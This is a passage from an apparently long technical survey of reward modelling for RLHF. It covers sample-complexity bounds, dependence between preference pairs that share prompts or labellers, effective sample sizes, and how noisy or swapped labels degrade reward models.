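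Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. The developer subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each response's estimated reward, then chooses the response with the highest result. D then loses because one comparison leaves its score very uncertain. In their four-response case, the regret then falls as 1/√n. In general, the regret is at most the estimation error multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which is small when the training pairs vary in the directions that distinguish the best responses. The data need not cover bad responses as well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

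Calculating the allowance exactly is impractical for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model serves a similar purpose, since it keeps the language model close to responses that the data cover.

### Removing the errors that never shrink

Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear reward functions includes terms for the function's curvature that do not shrink as n grows. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes these terms, so the bound falls to zero at the familiar rate of √(d/n), where d is now the number of parameters. The paper also removes a leftover term from the linear bound, but this matters less because Zhu and colleagues had already shown that one can set the term to zero, or let it shrink with n, without losing the rate.

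The nonlinear result holds only if the network can represent the true reward function exactly, the parameters lie within a small enough region, and n exceeds an unspecified threshold. Most importantly, every small change to the parameters must alter the reward difference on at least one training pair. Chen and colleagues measure this with the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the training pairs, and note that the bound is uninformative if that eigenvalue is zero. The matrix has one eigenvalue per parameter, but with n pairs at most n of them can be non-zero, so a network with 8 billion parameters trained on 12,000 pairs cannot meet the condition.

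### Deep networks

One can avoid this problem by bounding the error in the network's predictions instead of its parameters. Sun and colleagues do this with a truncated KL risk, which is the average of

p₀ × min(B, log(p₀ / p̂))

summed over the two possible outcomes of a comparison. Here p₀ is the true probability of an outcome and p̂ the predicted one. The cap B stops a single overconfident prediction from making the average infinite. They prove that, for large enough n,

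truncated KL risk ≤ C′ × B × L × φₙ × (log n)²

where L is the number of layers and φₙ is a constant times n to the power −(1+t)s / [(1+t)s + d]. In this exponent, d is the dimension of the embedding (the list of numbers that represents a prompt and response) and s is the smoothness of the true reward function. A smoothness of 2 means, roughly, that the function's slopes change only gradually. The number t, between 0 and 1, is higher when true preference probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1.

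For an embedding of 10 dimensions, a smoothness of 2 and t = 1, the exponent is −2/7, so halving φₙ takes about 11 times as many pairs. The size of the bound is a bigger problem than its slow rate. The cap keeps the risk at or below B, so the bound is informative only when C′Lφₙ(log n)² is below 1. Even on the generous assumption that C′ and L are both 1, this would take about 70 trillion pairs.

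The number of dimensions matters even more. With 4,096 dimensions, the exponent is about −1/1,000, and halving φₙ would require 2^1,025 times as many pairs.

### When preferences are clear

Luo and colleagues ask whether learning is easier when people clearly prefer the best response. For each prompt, they consider the probability that the best response beats another one. Their clear-preference condition limits the share of prompts on which this probability is close to 50%:

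share of prompts where the probability is at most ½ + u ≤ c × u^(m/(1−m))

for every u between 0 and ½, where c is a constant. The number m, between 0 and 1, measures clarity. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, m is ½. As m approaches 1, near-ties disappear.

Let E be the average squared error in the rewards, and let η be a threshold. If the best response leads by more than η, the model can choose wrongly only when its scores are off by at least η in total, which happens on at most a share E/η² of prompts, ignoring constants. If the lead is smaller than η, mistaking a close response for the best one loses at most η in reward. Without the condition, leads this small could occur on every prompt, so the regret is at most about η + E/η². The best choice of η makes this bound proportional to E^(1/3). With the condition, such small leads are rare, and the same calculation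 gives E^(1/(3−2m)).

Luo and colleagues also bound E for a deep network trained on N pairs. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the two results together give

regret ≤ N^(−s / [(d+2s)(3−2m)])

The table works this out for a smoothness of 2 and 10 dimensions.

| Clarity m | Exponent | Pairs needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | 1/21 | 2,097,152 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1/14 | 16,384 times as many |
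| 0.75 | 2/21 | about 1,450 times as many |
| Approaching 1 | 1/7 | 128 times as many |

The contrast between 2 million and 128 exaggerates the benefit of the clear-preference condition, because a simpler argument gives a better bound without it. When the model picks the wrong response, the reward lost is at most the sum of the model's errors on the chosen response and the best one, and this sum averages at most √(2E). This gives an exponent of 1/14, so halving the bound takes 16,384 times as many pairs, whatever the value of m. The condition improves on this only when m is above ½.

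Clear preferences also worsen the constant in Luo and colleagues' bound, an effect that doesn't appear in the exponents. The constant contains the same logistic slope as γ in the linear case, and this slope becomes tiny if the rewards can differ widely. Raising typical win rates from 55% to 85% could therefore help a good deal, but raising them further to 99.9% might make the bound worse. To avoid the same problem, Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses that are close in reward.

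The condition suits a short list of distinct options better than open-ended text. For almost any good response to the carpet question, there is another that differs by a word and is about as good. The best response therefore has many near-ties, which make m small, even though mistaking one of them for the best does little harm.

### Simulations with ambiguous labels

Luo and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial problem with 10 input dimensions and two possible responses. The reward for each response was a wavy function of the inputs, and the two rewards always summed to zero. They generated one set of labels from the Bradley-Terry model and another from Thurstone's. They used 16,384 pairs for training, 8,192 for validation and 16,384 for testing.

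One experiment used networks with 3 to 13 layers and widths from 4 to 4,096, and included 50 training runs for each configuration. Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose once they became too large for the data. A wide range of intermediate sizes performed almost equally well, so a developer could choose a reasonable network without knowing how smooth the reward function is.

The network sizes in the theorem are impractical. For 10 dimensions, a smoothness of 2 and 16,384 pairs, the formulas give a network about 1 million units wide and 48,000 layers deep. The largest networks in the simulation had about 20 million parameters.

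In the other experiment, the team used a network with 4 layers and a width of 64, and corrupted between 10% and 80% of the training and validation pairs. To corrupt a pair, they replaced its true preference probability with a random one between 40% and 60%, which made the label nearly random. As the share of corrupted pairs rose, regret on clean test data increased and varied more between runs, under both models of preference.

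Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. But corrupting 80% of the pairs leaves only about 3,300 useful labels, so some of the extra regret may come from having less data. The corruption also didn't depend on the true rewards, so it affected pairs with an obvious winner as often as close ones. Real ambiguous pairs often contain two responses of similar quality, and learning that they are similar is useful. These two experiments also don't test the predicted exponents, since both used a fixed number of training pairs.

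### A bound for the whole pipeline

The bounds so far treat reinforcement learning as a step that finds the best response under the learned reward. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) study that step directly in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. A developer trains a language model on n prompts and wants it to do equally well on new ones. Li and colleagues use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model's performance on any prompt can change if one training prompt is replaced. If the change is always small, the model cannot depend heavily on any one training prompt, so its training performance is a good guide to its performance on new prompts.

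One analysis proves that the gap between the trained model and the best possible one shrinks as n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. After T steps of gradient ascent, the bound on this gap is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2). If each step uses only a random sample of prompts, the first term becomes T^(−1/8), so halving that term takes 256 times as many steps.

These rates require the features of the possible responses to span more of the feature space as the number of prompts grows, until any new response's features lie almost entirely within the part already covered. This coverage condition is weaker than requiring the training prompts to cover every direction from the start. Li and colleagues prove that, under the stronger requirement, training recovers the true reward weights exactly, given enough prompts. For 10 features, their formula gives at least 1.5 million prompts for the result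 to hold with 95% probability, if the feature and true weight vectors have length at most 1.

Exact recovery is possible because Li and colleagues assume that the developer already has the true rewards. They describe their analysis as end-to-end, but it involves no human comparisons or learned reward model, and n is the number of prompts. Their bound therefore covers the error from training on a limited set of prompts. A learned reward model would add further error, which more prompts would not remove.

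### Do the premises hold?

Zhu and colleagues' linear bound treats the pairs as fixed, so pairs may share a prompt as long as their labels are independent. The labels in the invented dataset are not independent, because each ranking produces six of them. In Zhu and colleagues' version for rankings, n is the number of rankings, so the invented dataset has 2,000 observations instead of 12,000 and the bound is about 2.4 times as large. This larger bound still assumes that the 100 rankings by each labeller are independent.

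All the bounds for learned rewards also assume a correct model of how people choose. Luo and colleagues allow models other than Bradley-Terry, but the developer must know which one applies. If the model is wrong, more pairs reduce only the random part of the error. This is why unlimited labels could not correct the predictions for the labellers who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

The assumption that the true reward is a smooth function of known features is harder to assess. Sun and colleagues assume that a fixed embedding captures everything about a response that affects its reward, but developers usually train the whole network, so the embedding changes during training. Whether the reward is smooth also depends on the embedding. Adding the word "not" can turn good advice into dangerous advice, and a smooth reward function can reflect this only if the embedding places the two versions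 well apart. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful text usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the embedding. If that surface had 10 dimensions instead of 4,096, learning could be far easier than the bounds described here suggest, because they do not take advantage of the lower dimension.

Finally, Zhu et al. and Luo et al. assume that training finds the lowest possible loss. Sun et al. require only that it come close, but also assume that the network is sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero. Ordinary reward models are not sparse, and developers often stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum. Stopping early may improve the model's predictions, but these theorems do not apply to a model trained this way.

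### What remains useful

These bounds rest on too many doubtful premises and unknown constants for any developer to use them to decide how many pairs to buy for a language model. Their exponents are also unreliable as predictions because they partly reflect the method of proof. For 10 dimensions and a smoothness of 2, Sun and colleagues' bound on squared errors in preference probabilities shrinks with an exponent of up to 2/7, and Luo and colleagues' bound on squared errors in reward with an exponent of 1/7.

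The bounds are more helpful for diagnosing why a reward model is still inaccurate. If the cause is random error, more pairs of the same kind will help, though with diminishing returns. If the data miss some direction, the developer needs different pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, neither more pairs nor different ones will be enough.

The theory also suggests which pairs to add. Zhu and colleagues propose adding pairs of responses whose feature differences are least covered by the existing data. Chen and colleagues developed a related method, which chooses the pairs that most increase the smallest eigenvalue in their bound, and tested it on a simulated running robot. Their reward model had 84 parameters, and the simulator's reward function supplied the labels. After training on 100 pairs, the model ranked 73.4% of 10,000 pairs correctly. Adding 50 random pairs raised this to 77.4%,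 and adding 50 chosen by their method instead raised it to 96.4%.

This gain is large, but it comes from one small task with labels based on a known reward. Finding the smallest eigenvalue also takes much more computation as the number of parameters grows. A developer could apply the method to only the final layer of a language model, where 4,096 features give a matrix of manageable size. The method would then detect gaps only in the existing features and miss any distinction they don't capture.

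## Counting independent evidence when pairs share prompts and labellers

The invented dataset has 12,000 pairs, but they come from 2,000 rankings by 20 people. If one labeller misreads a prompt or has unusual tastes, many labels go wrong together. The dataset therefore gives less information about what people prefer than 12,000 labels from people who each judged one pair for a different prompt. The difference depends on what the pairs share and how strongly it affects the labels.

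### Sources of dependence

| What the pairs share | Why their labels are related | Pairs affected in the invented dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking | The order of some responses implies the order of others | 6 |
| A response | A labeller who overlooks an error in a response may overrate it in every comparison | 3 |
| A prompt | The prompt may be ambiguous, or about something the labeller knows little about | 6 |
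| A labeller | A personal taste, such as a liking for long answers, influences every ranking | 600 |
| Near-duplicate prompts | The responses are similar and the same considerations decide between them | 12 for two such prompts |

Each prompt's six pairs all come from one ranking here, because only one person ranked each set of responses. If a second person ranked the same responses, the two sets of labels would share a prompt but come from different rankings.

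Splitting a ranking of four responses into pairs gives six labels, but these contain less information than six independent labels. A labeller can rank four responses in 24 orders, while six independent labels have 64 possible outcomes. The other 40 outcomes contradict themselves, so no ranking can produce them. If every order is equally likely, the ranking carries log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, compared with 6 bits for six independent labels. The loss is greater for longer rankings, with nine responses giving 36 pairs but only 18.5 bits.

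Near-duplicate prompts are common in real data because users often send several versions of the same request. When preparing the data for InstructGPT, OpenAI removed duplicates among prompts that began with the same long passage and kept at most 200 prompts from any one user. It also split the data by user, so that nobody's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

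### Overfitting within a single pass

OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit.

Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one element of a batch (the group of examples that the network processes before each update). For a prompt with K responses, the loss is the average over its pairs:

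loss for one prompt = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × sum over pairs of log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The reward model stopped overfitting, and its validation accuracy and log loss were much better. Training also took less compute, because the network scores each response once and uses that score in every pair, so nine responses take 9 evaluations instead of 72. Averaging also gives every prompt the same weight, whereas in the shuffled dataset a prompt with nine responses counts six times as much as a prompt with four.

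The paper gives two possible explanations for the overfitting: correlation between labels from the same task, in the main text, and repetition, in a footnote. When a task has K responses, each appears in K − 1 pairs, so shuffling the pairs can lead to K − 1 separate updates on the same text. With nine responses, one pass over the pairs amounts to eight passes over the responses, and OpenAI's reward models tended to overfit after one such pass. Repetition would cause this problem even if a different person had labelled each pair.

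Keeping the pairs together removes the repetition but leaves the labels correlated. Suppose a labeller overlooks a serious error and ranks the worst of four responses first. Three of the six pairwise labels are then wrong, and all three favour that response. If the four scores start out equal, the combined gradient pushes them, from first place to last, in the proportions 3, 1, −1 and −3. The worst response still gets the strongest upward push, though only once.

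OpenAI's comparison can't show how much each cause contributed, because grouping also reduces the number of updates, which could explain part of the improvement. One pass over the invented dataset takes 188 updates in batches of 64 shuffled pairs, but only 32 in batches of 64 prompts, each with all six of its pairs. A better test would be to have a different labeller judge each of the six pairs for a prompt. If shuffling those pairs still caused overfitting, correlated judgements within a ranking could not be the reason.

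Shuffling also makes the training loss a less reliable estimate of the loss on new data. During the first pass, developers can normally use the loss on each batch, measured just before the update, as this estimate. Wang, Khardon and colleagues (2013) point out in *Online Learning with Pairwise Loss Functions* that the standard proof of this fails when pairs reuse items, because the model has already trained on part of the next pair. In the shuffled dataset, an average of 3.2 of the six pairs from each prompt arrive after both responses have already appeared in other pairs, so the running loss will be too low. If the pairs are grouped by prompt, each batch contains only new prompts and the estimate is more reliable, although the model has still trained on earlier pairs from the same labellers.

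### U-statistics

Statisticians have long studied U-statistics, which are averages over all the pairs that one can form from a set of independent items. To handle the dependence between pairs that share an item, Zhou, Lei and Kabán (2025), in *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling*, use the standard method of rearranging the pairs into sets that don't overlap.

With four responses, there are three such sets:

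- A–B and C–D
- A–C and B–D
- A–D and B–C

Four responses give six pairs, which can be split into three sets of two pairs with no response in common. If the responses are independent, so are the two pairs in each set. The average over all six pairs is the average of the three sets' averages, and it is at least as precise as the average of any one set. The six pairs are therefore worth at least two independent pairs. In general, all the pairs from n items are worth at least n/2 (rounded down) independent pairs.

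This theory suits the responses to a single prompt. The language model samples them independently, and in Sun and colleagues' account of labelling, the labeller adds an independent personal bias to the value of each. The ranking of four responses then depends on four independent perceived values, as the theory requires.

Two is only a guaranteed minimum. One can calculate the exact value for a reward model whose scores are unrelated to the labeller's ranking. The number of pairs on which two unrelated rankings of K items agree has a variance of K(K − 1)(2K + 5)/72, compared with K(K − 1)/8 if the pairs were independent. The ratio is (2K + 5)/9, or 1.44 for four responses, so the six pairs are worth 4.2 independent ones. For nine responses, the 36 pairs are worth 14.

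U-statistics do not cover the dataset as a whole, because labellers compared only 12,000 of the 32 million pairs its 8,000 responses could form, all within prompts. The responses also aren't independent, since four answer each prompt and 400 go to each labeller. *Three Rates of Convergence or Separation via U-Statistics in a Dependent Framework* (Duchemin, De Castro and Lacour, 2021) describes the case of dependent items as understudied. Its own results are for Markov chains, in which each item depends on the past only through the item before it, and they assume that the influence of early items fades. A labeller's liking for long answers, however, can affect the hundredth ranking as much as the first.

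### Dependency graphs

A more general approach requires only knowing which pairs might be dependent. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) surveys results that represent this information as a graph, in which each training pair is a point and a line joins any two points that may be dependent. One then colours the points so that no two joined points share a colour, so all the training pairs of one colour are independent of each other. The more colours this takes, the more dependence there may be.

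The bounds use the fractional chromatic number χ, a version of the smallest number of colours that allows a point to be part one colour and part another. In the invented dataset, the graph consists of separate groups in which every point is joined to every other, so χ is simply the size of the largest group. For an error measure between 0 and 1, the bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ

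error on new pairs ≤ error on training pairs + complexity term + √[χ log(1/δ) / (2n)]

where the complexity term depends on how flexible the model is. For independent pairs χ is 1, so the effect of dependence on the last term is to replace n with n/χ.

| What makes pairs dependent | χ | Effective number of pairs | Last term, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 12,000 | 1.1 percentage points |
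| Sharing a response | 3 | 4,000 | 1.9 |
| Sharing a prompt | 6 | 2,000 | 2.7 |
| Sharing a prompt or a labeller | 600 | 20 | 27 |

If pairs that share a labeller are dependent, the bound is useless. Even before adding the complexity term, the bound allows a reward model that gets 25% of its training pairs wrong to get 52% of new pairs wrong, which is worse than random guessing.

#### Pairs that share only a response

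*Graph-based Generalization Bounds for Learning Binary Relations* (London, Huang and Getoor, 2013) studies dependence that comes only from shared items. It defines the effective training size as m/ρ, where m is the number of pairs and ρ is the number of pairs containing the most common item. In the invented dataset, every response appears in three pairs, so the effective training size is 12,000/3 = 4,000.

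The effective size would also be 4,000 if labellers had compared only A with B and C with D for each prompt, so the labels for the other four pairs add nothing to the guarantee. London and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too pessimistic in such cases, and that stronger assumptions might support the intuition that extra dependent data helps.

Their theory is more helpful for comparing designs. Suppose the developer picks one response to each prompt and compares it with the other three. This takes 6,000 labels but gives an effective size of 2,000, whereas 4,000 labels on separate pairs would give 4,000. Choosing pairs at random is also inefficient. If labellers compared 12,000 random pairs from the 8,000 responses, the formula guarantees with 95% probability that no response would appear more than 13 times, which would make the effective size at least 920. These results assume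 that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the content of the responses, so they don't apply to best-of-N data.

#### The effect of one duplicate prompt

Because χ depends on the largest group, one unusual group can greatly distort the effective number of pairs. If two of the 2,000 prompts are near-duplicates, their pairs form a single group of 12. This raises χ from 6 to 12 and cuts the effective number of pairs from 2,000 to 1,000, although the other 1,998 prompts have not changed.

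The bounds in *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), do not have this problem. They replace χ with forest complexity, which measures how far a graph is from having no loops. For separate groups like those in the invented dataset, it is the sum of the squared group sizes, and

effective number of pairs = n² / forest complexity

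With 2,000 groups of six pairs, this formula gives an effective number of groups of 12,000² / 72,000 = 2,000. If two groups have near-duplicate prompts and are merged, the effective number falls only to 1,998. If pairs that share a labeller are dependent, it is again 20.

Dependence also makes the training error understate the true error by more, since training on one pair can improve the predictions for related pairs. Zhang and Amini give an upper limit on the average understatement for stable training algorithms. The limit is roughly proportional to the number of pairs in a group. It is about 6 times as large as for independent pairs if pairs that share a prompt are dependent, and about 600 times as large if pairs that share a labeller are.

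### Typical dependence

Dependency-graph bounds hold even if all the labels in a group are copies of one another. In practice the labels are only partly correlated, and the precision of an average depends on how strong the correlation is.

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 200 new prompts with four responses each, and each of 20 labellers ranks the responses to ten of the prompts. This gives 1,200 pairs, 60 from each labeller. Each pair scores 1 if the model ranks it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the model's true accuracy is p, each score has a variance of p(1 − p). Let a be the correlation between the scores of two pairs that share a prompt, and b the correlation for two pairs that share only a labeller.

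The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by 1,200². For any one pair, the terms are:

- p(1 − p) for the pair itself
- a × p(1 − p) for each of the 5 other pairs from the same prompt
- b × p(1 − p) for each of the 54 pairs that the same labeller judged for other prompts
- zero for each of the 1,140 pairs from other labellers

Adding these up for all 1,200 pairs gives

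variance of measured accuracy = [p(1 − p) / 1,200] × (1 + 5a + 54b)

The last factor is the variance inflation. Dividing the number of pairs by it gives the effective sample size.

At 70% accuracy, the standard error would be √(0.21/1,200), or 1.3 percentage points, if the pairs were independent. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.02, the variance inflation is 1 + 1 + 1.08 = 3.08. The standard error rises to 2.3 points and the effective sample size falls to about 390. The 95% confidence interval is then 65.4% to 74.6%, compared with 67.4% to 72.6% if the dependence is ignored.

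These correlations are invented, but they aren't extreme. A b of 0.02 means the model's accuracy varies between labellers with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, so it might be 64% for one person and 76% for another. An a of 0.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 points between prompts, including the differences between their labellers. The ranking format alone accounts for some of this correlation. Even for a reward model with random scores, the ratio of 1.44 from the previous calculation implies an average correlation of 0.09 within a prompt.

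Although b is only a tenth of a, it adds slightly more to the variance because it applies to so many more pairs. Its effect grows with the number of prompts per labeller. A test set as large as the full invented dataset, with 600 pairs per labeller, would have a variance inflation of 1 + 5a + 594b, or 13.9. Its effective sample size would be about 860, only 2.2 times as large for ten times as many pairs. With 20 labellers and a b of 0.02, the effective sample size could not exceed 20/0.02 = 1,000, however many prompts they ranked.

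The same formula gives the worst case when the correlations are as high as possible. For 12,000 pairs, the effective sample size is 2,000 when a is 1 and b is 0, and 20 when both are 1.

A single effective sample size can't describe training data, because training estimates many things at once and the labels may be more closely related for some than for others. Suppose 20 labellers judge 12,000 pairs, and they disagree about how long an answer should be but all dislike factual errors. The dataset then contains little more than 20 independent opinions on length, but it may contain thousands of nearly independent observations about errors. A reward model trained on it could learn to penalise errors reliably while its preference for length reflected the tastes of a few people.

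### More prompts, responses or labellers

The variance formula can also help a developer to plan a test set. If each labeller ranks the responses to q prompts, and each prompt gives P pairs, then

variance inflation = 1 + (P − 1)a + P(q − 1)b

The designs in this table all require labellers to read a total of 800 responses. In each case b is 0.02.

| Labellers | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Pairs | Effective sample size if a = 0.2 | Effective sample size if a = 0.5 |
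|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 4 | 1,200 | 390 | 260 |
| 20 | 400 | 2 | 400 | 290 | 290 |
| 20 | 100 | 8 | 2,800 | 320 | 170 |
| 40 | 200 | 4 | 1,200 | 480 | 300 |

Spreading the work over more labellers helps in both columns. Whether to use more prompts or more responses depends on a. A ranking of four makes good use of the reading time if pairs from the same prompt are only weakly related, but if they are strongly related, it is better to collect one comparison for each of twice as many prompts. The table slightly understates the value of long rankings because it keeps a fixed, even though a smaller share of the pairs overlap in a longer ranking.

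Labelling time also matters. Sorting four responses takes up to five comparisons, so 200 rankings may take 1,000. If labellers take longer to decide than to read, the developer could instead use those 1,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts with two responses each. With the same 20 labellers, the effective sample size would be about 500 instead of 390.

New labellers become more valuable as the budget grows. In the first design in the table, with a = 0.2, doubling the number of prompts raises the effective sample size from 390 to 560 if the same 20 people label them all, and to 780 if 20 new people label the extra prompts. The formula leaves out the cost of finding and training new labellers.

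#### Experiments on prompts and responses

*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) studies a related problem, training a search model to find passages that answer a query. It holds the total number of relevant passages fixed and compares labelling one passage for every query, two for half of the queries, three for a third and four for a quarter. The model ranked relevant results higher when the labels covered more queries with fewer passages each. The paper concludes that covering more queries is better when labels are expensive, as human labels are.

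This agrees with the case for more prompts, but the evidence is indirect. A language model labelled the passages, and it marked them as relevant instead of comparing them. The number of training epochs also varied from three to five. Most importantly, a second relevant passage for the same query may add less than a second response does in reward modelling, where the model can't learn from a prompt until it has two responses to compare.

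*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) studies reward models directly, but varies the test set instead of the training set. It kept the number of comparisons fixed, changed the number of responses per prompt, and measured how well accuracy on each test set predicted the regret from using the reward model. More responses per prompt made accuracy a better predictor for best-of-N selection, though the benefit soon faded as responses were added when the total number of comparisons was small. For PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, more responses per prompt gave no significant advantage.

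So the design that measures average accuracy most precisely may not best predict how useful a reward model will be. Best-of-N selection depends on finding the best of many responses to one prompt, and a test with only two responses per prompt gives little evidence of how well a reward model does this. The experiment simulated the labels using a golden reward model with added noise, so it had no differences between labellers to average out.

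Reducing dependence isn't the only goal in choosing training pairs. Sun and colleagues got better results from cross-prompt comparisons than from same-prompt ones, even though the cross-prompt comparisons could put the same response in several pairs and the basic same-prompt design used each response only once.

#### Evidence on labellers

None of these experiments varied the number of human labellers. The closest evidence comes from InstructGPT, for which OpenAI hired about 40 labellers. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested each model on the remaining group, with three random seeds. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%.

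Some of what the models learned was therefore specific to the people who labelled the training data. Most of it carried over to the held-out group, where accuracy was 19.6 points above chance, compared with 22.4 points for the training labellers. But every model learned from four fifths of the labellers, or about 32 people if all 40 took part, so the experiment doesn't show how much larger the drop would be with ten labellers, or whether hiring 100 would remove it.

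## Training on labels that are sometimes wrong

Hiring more labellers reduces the influence of any one person's tastes, but people still misread prompts, miss errors and click the wrong button. A label is noisy if the same labeller would choose differently after careful thought. Stable differences between people's preferences are a separate problem, since more care would not remove them.

### A constant flip rate

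The simplest model of noise reverses each label with the same probability e, the flip rate, whatever the pair. Suppose careful labellers prefer A to B with probability p. A recorded label favours A if the careful choice was A and no flip occurred, or if it was B and a flip did occur, so

recorded probability = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With a flip rate of e = 0.2, a 90% preference for response A becomes 74% in the labels. Any flip rate below one half leaves the order of each pair unchanged, but in this example the reward difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

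| True reward difference | Difference at e = 0.1 | At e = 0.2 | At e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 0.84 |

If each label has probability e of being flipped, training on the labels multiplies small reward differences by about 1 − 2e. Large differences shrink by a greater proportion, because the probability that a response is labelled as preferred cannot exceed 1 − e. At e = 0.2, this limits every learned difference to at most log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

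This uneven shrinkage means that the recorded probabilities no longer fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. At e = 0.2 the recorded differences are 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99, but in a Bradley-Terry model the last would be the sum of the first two, 1.14, so the trained model can only approximate the three differences.

Uneven shrinkage can even put responses in the wrong order. Suppose A leads D by 4, B leads C by 1.5 and C leads D by 1.5, so A's true lead over B is 1. Labellers compare only those first three pairs. With 20% of labels flipped, A's lead over D shrinks to 1.32, while the two smaller leads shrink to 0.80 each, which puts B ahead of D by 1.60. A model fitted to unlimited labels would therefore score B above A. Only pairs that labellers compare directly are sure to keep their order.

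Noise also reduces the information in each label. When two responses have nearly equal rewards, a label with flip rate e carries (1 − 2e)² as much information as a clean one. At e = 0.2, the 12,000 pairs in the invented dataset would then be as informative as about 4,300 clean pairs, or about 2,300 if the rewards in each pair differed by 2. These figures assume that the developer knows the flip rate.

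### Swapping labels on purpose

To measure the effect on real data, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu trained reward models from DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) for one epoch each, then tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. DeBERTa's accuracy fell as follows.

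| Share of labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Swapping half the labels removes all the information from them, so accuracy at that point was no better than chance. The average margin (the labelled winner's score minus the loser's) fell much sooner than accuracy. According to fitted curves, the margin halved when 16% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

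The flip-rate formula predicts that margins will halve by the time 25% of labels are flipped. DeBERTa's did, but Gemma's did not. The formula describes a model that minimises the loss on unlimited data, whereas these models were trained for only one pass, and the size of their scores also depended on how far training had progressed.

The unswapped labels were noisy too. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong, because researchers agreed with its labellers on only about 63% of pairs. That estimate may be too low. If every pair had a right answer, and researchers and labellers made errors independently and at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25% for each group. Close pairs and differing tastes probably explain some of the disagreement, but the swaps clearly added to substantial existing noise.

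#### Why accuracy hides the damage

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random label flips don't change that on average. It also hides changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, the DeBERTa models disagreed with their counterparts trained without swaps on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of this disagreement would arise between any two training runs.

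As the labels became less reliable, the scores also correlated more strongly with response length. The correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With 50% swapped, the rank correlation was 0.39, even though those labels did not favour long responses on average.

#### What smaller margins may do later

Smaller margins are not always harmful. If labellers reverse 20% of their choices, a model that predicts 74% instead of 90% is calibrated to their labels. If all the scores shrink by the same factor, a developer can compensate by retuning the drift penalty in reinforcement learning.

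Retuning cannot correct for large reward differences shrinking more than small ones. At e = 0.2, true differences of 2 and 6 become 0.99 and 1.38, so the reward model penalises a disastrous response only 1.4 times as much as a mediocre one, when it should penalise it three times as much. Training then does less to discourage rare but serious failures.

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so shrinkage alone cannot affect it. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The improvement over a random response was 0.335 for the uncorrupted model and fell to zero as the share of swapped labels approached 50%. The swaps therefore also damaged the ranking. Every reward model's own scores for its picks still rose with N, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady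 improvement in every case.

#### Which swaps do most harm

Wu also swapped 30% of labels, chosen by margin. Swapping labels on the pairs with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both kinds of model, whereas swapping them on the pairs with the highest margins left it largely intact. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are far more damaging than errors on clear ones.

Wu's result is the opposite of what one would expect. If a reward model has one feature, the differences in that feature between paired responses follow a normal distribution, and the labels always favour the better response, then at the start of training each pair pushes the feature's weight in proportion to its difference. The 30% of pairs with the largest differences supply 58% of the total push, and the 30% with the smallest supply 7%. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the smallest differences would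 therefore leave 86% of the push, while reversing them on the pairs with the largest would push the weight in the wrong direction. Wu does not specify which scores defined the margins, and the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### Replacing labels at random

The second corruption experiment uses graded preferences. In HelpSteer2, labellers choose one of seven levels, from −3 (the first response is much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained on these labels with an ordinal loss instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, using learned thresholds to divide the range of reward differences into seven intervals, one for each level. They replaced some labels with random draws from the seven levels, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the corrupted data and scored it on two public test sets.

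Only three of the seven levels reverse any given preference, so replacing 25% of labels reverses about 11% of them.

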